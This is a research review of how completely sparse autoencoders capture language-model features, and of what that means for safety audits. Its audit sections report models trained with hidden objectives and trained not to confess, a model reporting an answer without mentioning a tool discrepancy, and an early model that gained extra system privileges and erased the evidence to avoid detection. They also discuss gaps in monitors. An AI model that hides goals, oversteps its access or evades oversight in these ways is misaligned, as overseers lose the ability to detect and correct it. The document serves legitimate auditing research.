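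*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trains ordinary dictionaries on the activations of language models with random weights. These models have learned nothing, yet in many settings the dictionaries reconstructed their activations about as well as those of trained models, and the latents were about as easy to describe. Some of what makes a latent interpretable may therefore come from the text rather than from what the model has learned.

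These baselines also bear on Vafaii and colleagues' results on Gemma-2-2B. With 524,288 latents on layer 12, BeFOND scored 0.789 on a larger set of probing tasks, compared with 0.774 for the best alternative trained on as much data. On editing, it scored 0.827, compared with 0.748. The editing gain is stronger evidence than the probing gain, which is small compared with what random latents can achieve. However, Vafaii and colleagues did not test a partly random version of BeFOND. Neither the probing nor the editing test measures rare features separately, so BeFOND's advantage on the rarest quarter of features has been shown only on synthetic data.

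## Measurements of what dictionaries of real models miss

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so researchers estimate coverage indirectly. Some check whether a dictionary has latents for concepts the model can clearly use. Others compare separately trained dictionaries or study the part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct.

### London boroughs and rare concepts

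In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They counted a latent as dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The last column is calculated from their percentages.

| Latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
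| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones.

To look for a concept, the researchers gave Claude a short text ending in its name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude described each latent, and a human rater judged whether any description singled out the concept or part of it. Claude could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the test can miss a latent that ranks below fifth or has a poor description.

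They then tested chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group. Whether a concept had a latent depended strongly on how often its name appeared in the training text. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a latent at a frequency slightly below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live latents}} ,$$

which for the largest dictionary is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues speculate that this reflects Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary gave its $N$ live latents to the $N$ most common concepts, its threshold would then be proportional to $1/N$.

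The frequencies are approximate, since a search for the element "lead" also finds the verb. The dictionaries' training text closely resembled Claude's, so a rare concept might lack a latent either because the dictionary was trained on few examples of it or because Claude represents it poorly.

If the pattern holds for larger dictionaries, representing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens takes about a billion live latents. If 65 per cent of latents are dead, the dictionary would need nearly three billion in total, about 85 times as many as the largest dictionary has. But the death rate might keep rising. Between the two larger dictionaries, eight times as many latents gave only 4.3 times as many live ones, and if that trend continued, the total would be about 19 billion. If almost no latents died, it would be little more than one billion.

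Better revival methods would not remove the need for data. If each concept must appear a fixed number of times in the training data for a dictionary to learn it, the data must grow in proportion to the number of concepts. Templeton and colleagues think they have probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model contains. They expect that finding every feature with their methods would take much more computation than training Claude did.

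Some of the 65 per cent may also be working latents for rare concepts, since a latent that fires on average once in 12 million tokens has about a 43 per cent chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million.

### Concepts that share latents

A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together specify New York City. A few latents can represent many concepts this way, since 20 latents that are each on or off have more than a million possible combinations. Counting missing latents can therefore overstate how much information a dictionary loses. But a user has to know which combination to look for, and this one also fits Buffalo, another large non-capital city in New York state.

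Combinations of latents may also change with context, so a set that identifies a concept in one sentence may fail to identify it in another. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, using dictionaries for language models, mainly the small Gemma 3 270M. They built 200 series of phrases by adding up to five adjectives to a noun, and recorded which latents were active on the noun itself. Latents that had been active on the bare noun became inactive when adjectives were added. If latents combined by simple addition, "yellow shovel" would keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". On artificial data, sufficiently wide dictionaries came close to the expected combinations.

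### The recovery principle

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a theoretical reason to expect dictionaries to find common features first. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few features from a fixed list, which they call atoms, and that the atoms' directions are distinct enough for their strengths to be recoverable. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, with the atoms numbered from most to least common. Their recovery principle states that a dictionary of $m$ latents has a close match for every atom with

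$$p_i\;\ge\;C\sum_{j>m}p_j .$$

The sum is the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the $m$ most common. The constant $C$ depends on how close the match must be, but not on the size of the dictionary or the number of atoms.

The proof also assumes that each atom sometimes occurs without each of the others, and that the strengths of active atoms vary freely. The same number of atoms must be active on every input, and the dictionary must use that number of latents. Training must also bring the loss within a constant factor of the lowest possible value. The last condition fails in the first test by Korznikov and colleagues, where a perfect dictionary existed but three designs left about a third of the variance unexplained.

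The guarantee is also weak. If frequencies fall as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ above 1, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. For $\alpha=2$, a dictionary 100 times as large guarantees ten times as many atoms. Under Zipf's law ($\alpha=1$) with $C=1$, even the most common atom has no guarantee until the number of latents reaches about 37 per cent of the number of atoms. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

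They tested three predictions on two embedding models, one from Google's Gemini family and one called Nemotron, which turn a whole text into a single vector. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 latents. The first prediction was that latents for common atoms persist as dictionaries grow. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6 per cent of directions (Gemini) and 69.4 per cent (Nemotron) had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. Chance cannot explain this, since the closest of 131,072 random directions to any given direction in Gemini's 3,072 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09.

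The second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different texts share the atoms common in both. Between 26 and 59 per cent of dictionary directions matched across data sets. Principal components, which also depend on the data, matched in at most 15 per cent of cases and usually in about 1 per cent.

The third prediction is that large dictionaries have latents for both a general feature and its special cases. Average scores on prefixes, places and species were highest at the two largest sizes. Some general features disappeared at medium sizes and returned at larger ones. The table shows this for the Gemini latent that best tracks words starting with "a". It lists, for each two-letter beginning, the share of words on which that latent fires.

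| Latents in dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the medium dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over part of the general direction. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed as many active latents in the smaller dictionaries as in the largest, so the limit on active latents may have caused the dip.

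These tests are evidence that dictionaries find common features reliably, but they are weak evidence of how many features are missing. The persistent Gemini directions number about 3,000, which is 2 per cent of the latents in the largest dictionary. A direction could also persist because every dictionary makes the same error. Peng and colleagues leave the token-by-token activations inside language models for later work, and most of the contrary evidence comes from those activations.

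### Different latents from different random starts

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the same activations of Pythia 160M, a small language model, in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and dictionary direction both matched those of the same latent in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. Only 42 per cent of latents were shared. For dictionaries of 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B activations, the figure was 30 per cent.

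The overlap fell when the dictionaries were larger or had more active latents, and rose with longer training. It was higher for ReLU autoencoders with a sparsity penalty than for TopK ones.

Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a typical run's latents appeared in none of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42 per cent chance of reappearing in each run, only $0.58^8$, or about 1.3 per cent, would be absent from all eight. Some latents must therefore be much more likely to reappear than others.

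Many of the latents that appeared in only one run had clear descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a single run probably misses some interpretable features. Clear descriptions are limited evidence for this, however, because latents in dictionaries of language models with random weights can have them too.

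Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured each latent's chance of reappearing in another training run. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2 and matched latents by dictionary direction alone, a looser test than Paulo and Belrose used. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, with a match in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, with a match in at most 5 per cent. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8 per cent.

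The unstable latents fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones did less damage to reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The descriptions of unstable latents mostly concerned spelling, such as words containing "cran". Few latents were stable on a GPT-2 with random weights, so stability distinguishes a trained model from an untrained one better than descriptions do.

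The unstable latents occupied much the same subspace in every run, although their individual directions changed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial features in a 32-dimensional space, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. Every run found the plane, but the directions within it differed and reappeared only about 25 per cent of the time. In such a case, another run adds new latents without reaching a new part of the space. The dictionary represents the plane, but the 20 features still lack entries of their own.

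Agreement between runs does not prove that a dictionary is good either. The ReLU dictionaries in the same study had almost no unstable latents, but they explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for TopK dictionaries at a similar sparsity.

### Latents that miss some of their own cases

A latent can have the right direction and still be an unreliable detector. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined a latent for Gemma-2-2B that fires on tokens starting with "S". It works fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but does not fire on "short". A latent specific to "short" fires instead, and its direction includes a small "starts with S" component. This component is about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much "starts with S" as the main latent does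 when it fires.

Chanin and colleagues found that switching off the "short" latent greatly weakened Gemma's tendency to name the correct first letter. When they first removed the "S" component from the latent's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. They use the term absorption for what happened here, where the specific "short" latent took over the role of the general "S" feature on this token.

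Sparsity favours this arrangement for the same reason it favoured a merged latent for "animal and dog" in the last section. Chanin and colleagues showed the effect with artificial features in perpendicular directions. A parent feature was active on 25 per cent of inputs, and its child was active on 5 per cent, only ever alongside the parent. The dictionary learned a latent with exactly the parent's direction, but this latent was inactive whenever the child was active, so it missed a fifth of the parent's occurrences.

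The coverage measure $C_\tau$ gives misleading results here. With a threshold of 0.8, it counts the parent as covered, although the parent's latent misses a fifth of the parent's cases. The child's latent fires on exactly the right inputs, but it points along the sum of the parent and child directions. Its cosine with the child's direction is only 0.71, so the measure counts the child as missing.

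Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latent does not fire at all and one other latent clearly takes its place. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for dictionaries, extends the measure to partial absorption and to cases that several latents share. Its example is a latent that fires on 95 per cent of tokens starting with "S" and misses an arbitrary 5 per cent. Reading the texts that activate a latent cannot reveal such a gap, because those texts do not include the missed cases.

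The return of the "a" latent in the largest Gemini dictionary suggests that absorption may decrease again when a dictionary has enough latents and enough of them are active. Chanin and colleagues mostly compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, which might be in the middle of the dip. Varying dictionary size and sparsity separately over a wider range on one language model could test this.

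### Unexplained error

Whatever a dictionary fails to reconstruct could contain missing features. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a linear map from the activation $x$ to the error,

$$x-\hat x\;\approx\;Bx ,$$

and tested it on other activations. It predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary, and typically about half. This suggests that the dictionaries mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces.

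Wider dictionaries had less of this predictable error. In the middle layers, the remaining, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as width increased, provided the number of active latents stayed about the same. Engels and colleagues therefore think the features that larger dictionaries would still learn are mainly in the predictable part. New dictionaries trained on each part gave this some support. The one for the predictable part had latents that were easier to describe and left 54 per cent of that part's variance unexplained, compared with 59 per cent for the nonlinear part.

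The nonlinear part of the error still matters, because adding back either part improved the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. If the nonlinear part does not consist of features with fixed directions, a larger dictionary of the same kind may never capture it.

Larger dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. The dictionaries seem to share weaknesses even though they were trained separately, which matters for any attempt to estimate missing features by comparing them.

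The size of the error does not limit the number of missing features either. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a billion and accounts for 1 per cent of the activation's variance on that token. It then contributes $10^{-11}$ of the total variance. A dictionary that explains 99 per cent of the variance could lack a billion such features, if their directions hardly overlap. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries explained at least 65 per cent, so they could lack many more.

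### Scores that grow with dictionary size

Tests based on lists of concepts share the weakness of the probing test in the last section, and lucky matches become more likely as the dictionary grows. Suppose a property is present in 10 of 20 examples, and each latent fires on each example with a chance of one half. Each latent then has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching the property on all 20 examples, so a dictionary of a million latents would contain about one that matches by chance. Real latents fire less often and are not independent, but a larger dictionary still has more candidates for a lucky match.

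Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, confirmed this on dictionaries for two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They matched latents to properties that people had labelled in the images, and matching scores rose with dictionary size even when the dictionaries were untrained. They therefore subtract the score of an untrained dictionary of the same size, which serves the same purpose as the frozen random baselines in the last section. Without this correction, part of the advantage of mean-centred dictionaries of ESM3 could also come from having more live latents to choose from.

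They also made pairs of images that differed in one property, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly, and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off with that property. Larger dictionaries tended to do worse on this test, and moderate sizes offered the best compromise. The matching score can therefore rise while the latents become less reliable. This problem is less likely to affect the frequency threshold in Claude, because Templeton and colleagues examined only the five most active latents on each concept instead of searching the whole dictionary for the best match.

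### A capture-recapture illustration

Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have not yet seen. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Efron and Thisted applied the same reasoning to Shakespeare's vocabulary, treating words as species. In capture-recapture, a simple version of this reasoning, a biologist marks some animals, releases them, and later counts how many in a second catch are marked.

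As an illustration only, suppose two dictionaries have 10,000 live latents each and share 3,000. If every latent stands for one feature, the second dictionary has found 30 per cent of the features in the first. If it finds every other feature equally easily, it covers 30 per cent of them all, so the total is

$$\frac{10{,}000\times10{,}000}{3{,}000}\approx 33{,}000 .$$

The two dictionaries together contain 17,000 different latents, so about 16,000 features would be missing from both.

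The estimate depends entirely on those assumptions. Every row of the next table would, on average, produce the same observation of two dictionaries of 10,000 latents with 3,000 in common.

| What the model and dictionaries are like | True number of features |
|---|---|
| Every feature has a 30% chance of being in each dictionary | 33,000 |
| 2,500 features are always found, and 112,500 others have a 1-in-15 chance | 115,000 |
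| As in the first row, plus a million features that neither dictionary can find | 1,033,000 |
| Half of each dictionary's latents are spurious and never match anything | 8,300 |

Features that are easy to find make the overlap large and the estimate too low. More precisely, if feature $i$ has a chance $q_i$ of being in each dictionary and there are $M$ features, the formula gives about

$$M\,\frac{(\text{average of } q_i)^2}{\text{average of } q_i^2},$$

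which equals $M$ only when all the chances are equal. Features that neither dictionary can find leave the observed counts unchanged, however many there are. Spurious latents have the opposite effect, because they enlarge both dictionaries without adding to the overlap. The matching rule matters as well. A stricter one that accepted only 2,000 pairs would raise the estimate to 50,000.

Real dictionaries show signs of all these problems. Paulo and Belrose's results from nine runs rule out that every feature is equally likely to be learned. Engels and colleagues found that different dictionaries fail on the same tokens, which suggests shared blind spots. Two of the GPT-2 dictionaries by Gerasimov and colleagues share about 75 per cent of their 16,384 latents, which gives an estimate of about 22,000 features. But an unstable latent recurs in at most four of the other 95 runs. If every run has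 about as many unstable latents as the one Gerasimov and colleagues examined, the 96 runs contain at least roughly 30,000 different unstable directions. The estimate of 22,000 is too low if these are all features, but it may be too high if they are arbitrary choices within a shared subspace, and therefore spurious for this purpose.

How many features a dictionary misses is also a separate measure from how often those features occur. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) similarly distinguishes the number of undiscovered species from their combined share of the population. Suppose a model had a billion features whose frequencies followed Zipf's law. A dictionary with latents for the 12 million most common would cover 1.2 per cent of the features but about 79 per cent of feature activity.

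The test on London boroughs is also a kind of capture-recapture, with a list drawn up by people as the first sample. The 11.7 million live latents covered 60 per cent of the boroughs. If they covered the same share of all Claude's features, the total would be about 20 million. Templeton and colleagues guess that their dictionary is orders of magnitude short of the full set. The boroughs are a poor sample for this estimate because people write about them far more often than about most of the things a language model has encountered.

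## What an audit based on an incomplete dictionary can claim

An audit checks an AI model for hidden or unintended behaviour, often before its release. Auditors may search a dictionary for latents that represent something harmful, such as deceiving users. Missing latents have little effect on a claim that the model has a particular harmful feature, but a claim that it has no others can become nearly worthless.

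### Findings and all-clears

An auditor needs to study only one latent to support a finding. If the latent seems to represent deception, the auditor can check whether it fires on new examples of deception and whether strengthening it makes the model's answers more deceptive. The results don't depend on how many other features lack latents.

A finding still needs careful wording. Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet related to deception, bias and dangerous content, but they caution that a model can represent lying without being able to lie or actually lying. Because of absorption, a latent may also fail to activate in some cases where its feature is present, so it can show that the feature exists but not how often it is active.

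A clean audit is evidence that a model has no problem only to the extent that the audit would have detected one. Suppose an auditor searches a dictionary for latents that represent 1,000 known concepts and finds them for 800.

| Concepts | Tested | With a latent | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 700 | 672 | 96% |
| Less common | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Rare | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

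A harmful feature that is active only in unusual situations is a rare concept, so its chance of having a latent is closer to 8 per cent than to 80 per cent.

Suppose the auditor starts with a 10 per cent belief that the model has such a feature. The auditor would recognize its latent 90 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives the remaining probability as

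$$P(\text{harmful feature}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{p\,(1-0.9c)}{1-0.9c\,p},$$

where $p=0.1$ is the initial belief and $c$ is the coverage. With the average coverage of 80 per cent, the probability falls to 3.0 per cent. With the 8 per cent that applies to rare features, it falls only to 9.3 per cent, so the search has provided almost no reassurance. Complete coverage would reduce it to 1.1 per cent, and the rest would come from the auditor's own chance of overlooking the latent.

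### The hope of checking every feature

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) suggested that if researchers could go through every feature in a model, they might be able to show that it has no mechanism for, say, deliberately deceiving people. This idea is called enumerative safety.

A complete list would be necessary but not sufficient. The auditor would also have to understand each entry correctly and consider how entries work together. A model could combine harmless features for "the user trusts me" and "this statement is false" in a harmful way.

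It is also hard to know when a dictionary is complete. In January 2024, Anthropic described an attempt on very small networks that recognize handwritten digits, with 16 to 64 neurons per layer. The researchers hoped to see an "elbow" in the reconstruction error, a point beyond which more latents would hardly reduce it, because that would have suggested that the dictionary contained all the features. They saw no elbow, and a low error required either about as many latents as training images or many active latents per image. They said their newer work had the same problem, since it kept producing interpretable features but no clear evidence that these were the true features or that the researchers had "found all of them".

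Four months later, to show that individual latents from Claude 3 Sonnet were reliable, Templeton and colleagues measured how often the relevant concept was present when a latent fired. An objection in an online forum was that safety depends at least as much on a different probability. The two are

$$P(\text{concept present}\mid\text{latent fires})\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{latent exists}\mid\text{feature is important}).$$

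Nearly all of a dictionary's latents can match real features even when many important features have no latent. Inspecting the existing latents, however carefully, gives no estimate of how many important features are missing. The chance of finding a particular feature also depends on the training run, since two dictionaries trained on the same data can share fewer than half their latents.

### The auditing game

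Researchers can plant a fault in a model to estimate how likely an audit is to find one. In 2025, Samuel Marks and others trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not find it.

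The objective concerned reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained Claude on documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 preferences all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring chocolate in recipes. They then trained Claude to act on 47 of these preferences without revealing why.

In a follow-up by Trenton Bricken and others, AI agents replaced the human teams. The agents could succeed with a dictionary trained on the same data as the altered model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that the successful dictionary may have been little more than a way to search the training data for incriminating text. An auditor who doesn't know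 what is wrong with a model can't make sure the dictionary's training data contains examples of it.

The natural language autoencoder replaces the list of latents with ordinary text. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, takes a single activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. Another copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Both copies are first trained on text summaries, which keeps the descriptions readable.

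Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then repeated the auditing game with a different agent. They trained a dictionary and a natural language autoencoder on general text, without the invented documents. The dictionary did not reliably help the agent, whatever other tools the agent had. It had latents for individual preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that the model was exploiting reward models' biases. With the natural language autoencoder, the agent could identify this root cause even without access to any training data.

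This is an example of a coverage gap. An auditor using the dictionary could correctly have reported an odd preference for chocolate, but would have been wrong to report that there were no other problems.

The natural language autoencoder also had gaps. It revealed the root cause when trained on a layer just before the middle of the model, but versions trained on a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned specific preferences and not reward models. The autoencoder also did not significantly increase the number of preferences the agent found. When the agent could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, simple text search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

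### A benchmark with 56 altered models

The auditing game involves one planted objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. Combining these options gave 56 models.

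An agent run by Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool, which had another model write many text openings for the altered model to continue. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model.

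Missing latents may not be the main reason. The tool recorded the 50 most active latents per token on 50 general prompts, and discarded tokens whose latents had no common theme. A latent for a behaviour that appears only in special situations might never fire on those prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often failed to use a tool enough, could not separate useful evidence from noise, or did not turn the evidence into the right guess. The chance that an audit finds a feature is therefore a product:

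$$P(\text{latent exists})\times P(\text{it fires on the audit's text})\times P(\text{the auditor recognizes it}),$$

where each later factor assumes that the earlier conditions hold. If they are 80, 50 and 50 per cent, the audit finds the feature only 20 per cent of the time, although coverage is high.

The success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models that had learned it from example conversations, the tool's advantage over ordinary chat was much smaller, and the stronger training against confession removed most of it. Good results on one type of planted fault are therefore weak evidence about faults that arise in other ways.

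### Interpretability in pre-release audits

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied in Russian. This led the researchers to look for training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers, which they found.

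Opus 4.6 had calculated a sum as 491, but a rigged tool returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it was relying on its earlier calculation. The researchers then traced how a dictionary's latents influenced the answer, and found that one for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. The dictionary only had to contain the latents involved, so it did not have to be complete.

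Similar findings came from later models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to gain extra system privileges and then removed the evidence. The descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used the same method to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned.

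These findings need independent support because the descriptions often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specifics, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. For Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, but Chen (2026) reports in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that unsupported details increased with training. Chen used other models and a different evaluation method, which may explain the disagreement.

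When the descriptions show no sign of a problem, that is only weak evidence that there is none. To test whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being evaluated, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 50 random tokens from each response. In ten of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated such a suspicion in more than 5 per cent of responses, and in seven of those ten the model never stated it. But in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method detected suspicion less often than the model stated it.

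The researchers attribute this mainly to the small sample. If the relevant passage takes up 20 of a response's 5,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens misses it completely about 82 per cent of the time. But better sampling may not be enough, because the descriptions of tokens right next to the model's open remarks did not express suspicion either.

Describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, so Bazzani and Mossing tried describing the average activation over a window of tokens. This worked well for invented facts that ran through a whole passage, but it worked less well with larger windows for a secret word that appeared mainly at one position. Averaging over 64 tokens reduces a signal from a single token to 1/64 of its strength, so this method is most likely to miss brief signals.

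Training for reconstruction can also remove information that an auditor needs. Bazzani and Mossing tested natural language autoencoders on Qwen3-8B during 500 training steps. After the first 100, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at identifying a book's historical period and the methods the model used for maths problems, possibly because this information helps reconstruction too little to be worth including in a short description. Dictionaries have a similar problem with rare features.

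### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that severe, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely" in its models. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. Anthropic lists as a limitation that misalignment which appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects. A harmful feature that rarely activates would be an example.

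Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had indeed been low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

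The review was relatively brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact it or block its publication, but made no redactions. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's conclusion did not require a complete search for misalignment, because an undiscovered harmful feature matters less if the model cannot cause a catastrophe. That argument weakens as models become more capable, so a conclusion that a model is safe then has to depend more on how much misalignment the search would have found.

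### Larger dictionaries and useful leads

Larger dictionaries would narrow the gap because they cover rarer concepts, but the computation needed to train them rises quickly. Templeton and colleagues note that this computation is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. Covering concepts that occur once in a billion tokens would take about 85 times as many live latents as their largest dictionary has. If the training data also had to grow 85-fold, the computation would increase about 7,000-fold.

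Choosing the training data well takes fewer resources. A dictionary trained on text with many examples of fraud is more likely to learn features related to fraud than one trained on general text. This helps when auditors know what they are looking for, as the follow-up to the auditing game showed, but it does little to reveal faults nobody has thought of.

Another response, which is often right, is that an audit needs good leads rather than a full list of features. If a harmful behaviour involves ten features, and each independently has an 8 per cent chance of having a latent, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one has a latent. In the language-switching case, a lead helped researchers find the faulty training data.

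But a lead helps only if the auditor recognizes its importance. In the auditing game, a latent for chocolate in recipes is a clue to the planted objective, yet the agent using the dictionary did not reliably identify the objective from such clues. If the search produces no leads, the auditor again has to ask how likely the search was to produce one.

### Watching the reconstruction error

An auditor could also monitor the reconstruction error $x-\hat x$. If a feature has no latent, part of its contribution may remain in this error, so an unusually large error could indicate a missing feature.

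We can estimate when this would work. Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions and the dictionary leaves 35 per cent of their variance unexplained, with Gaussian error that is equally large in every direction. A feature missing from the dictionary then adds 1 per cent of the variance, all in one direction.

If the auditor knows that direction, the feature is easy to detect, because it is about 11 times the standard deviation of the usual error there. A monitor that tracks only the total squared error does much worse, because the total rises by only 1.3 standard deviations. If the monitor is sensitive enough to catch half of such cases, it also flags about 10 per cent of ordinary tokens. It would probably do even worse with real activations, because some ordinary tokens are consistently harder to reconstruct than others.

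Monitoring the reconstruction error is most useful for detecting missing features that are strong, or weaker ones whose direction is already known. If the same missing feature occurs many times, an auditor could also collect tokens with large errors and look for a direction they share, but this helps less with a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens. Monitoring fails if other latents combine to reconstruct the missing feature, because there is then no error to detect.

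### Neurons as a complete list

A more radical response is to study the language model's own neurons, meaning the hidden units in the layers that process each token separately. The model has a fixed number of neurons, so a list of them can be complete. Researchers had turned from neurons to dictionaries because they attributed the neurons' mixed responses to superposition.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes this explanation. Almost no neurons were easy to interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network that supplied much of the original evidence. After Cammarata changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were. Smaller versions of the network had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that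 combined unrelated concepts.

Cammarata makes a similar argument about language models. A neuron can take strongly positive or strongly negative values, and each of these poles can have its own role. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles had one main role, often with small offshoots, and about 7 per cent had two related roles. About 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

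Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested neurons in another Qwen model. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent, which suggests that the strongest activations carry most of the important information. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Another model, using these descriptions, could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

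These results make neurons a serious alternative to dictionaries, but listing every neuron does not fully explain what they do. In a model with a million neurons, each with two poles, 2 per cent of the poles would be 40,000 left unexplained. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings, such as a Colorado neuron that occasionally has a role related to tornadoes. If a neuron has a second role in 1 per cent of its strong activations, a description that omits that role can still be right about the other 99 per cent.

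The 2.9 per cent increase in loss is an average, so it can hide rare cases. It could be spread across all tokens, or it could come entirely from one token in 1,000, whose loss would then increase by 29 times the average loss. An auditor looking for unusual behaviour would need to know which is closer to the truth.

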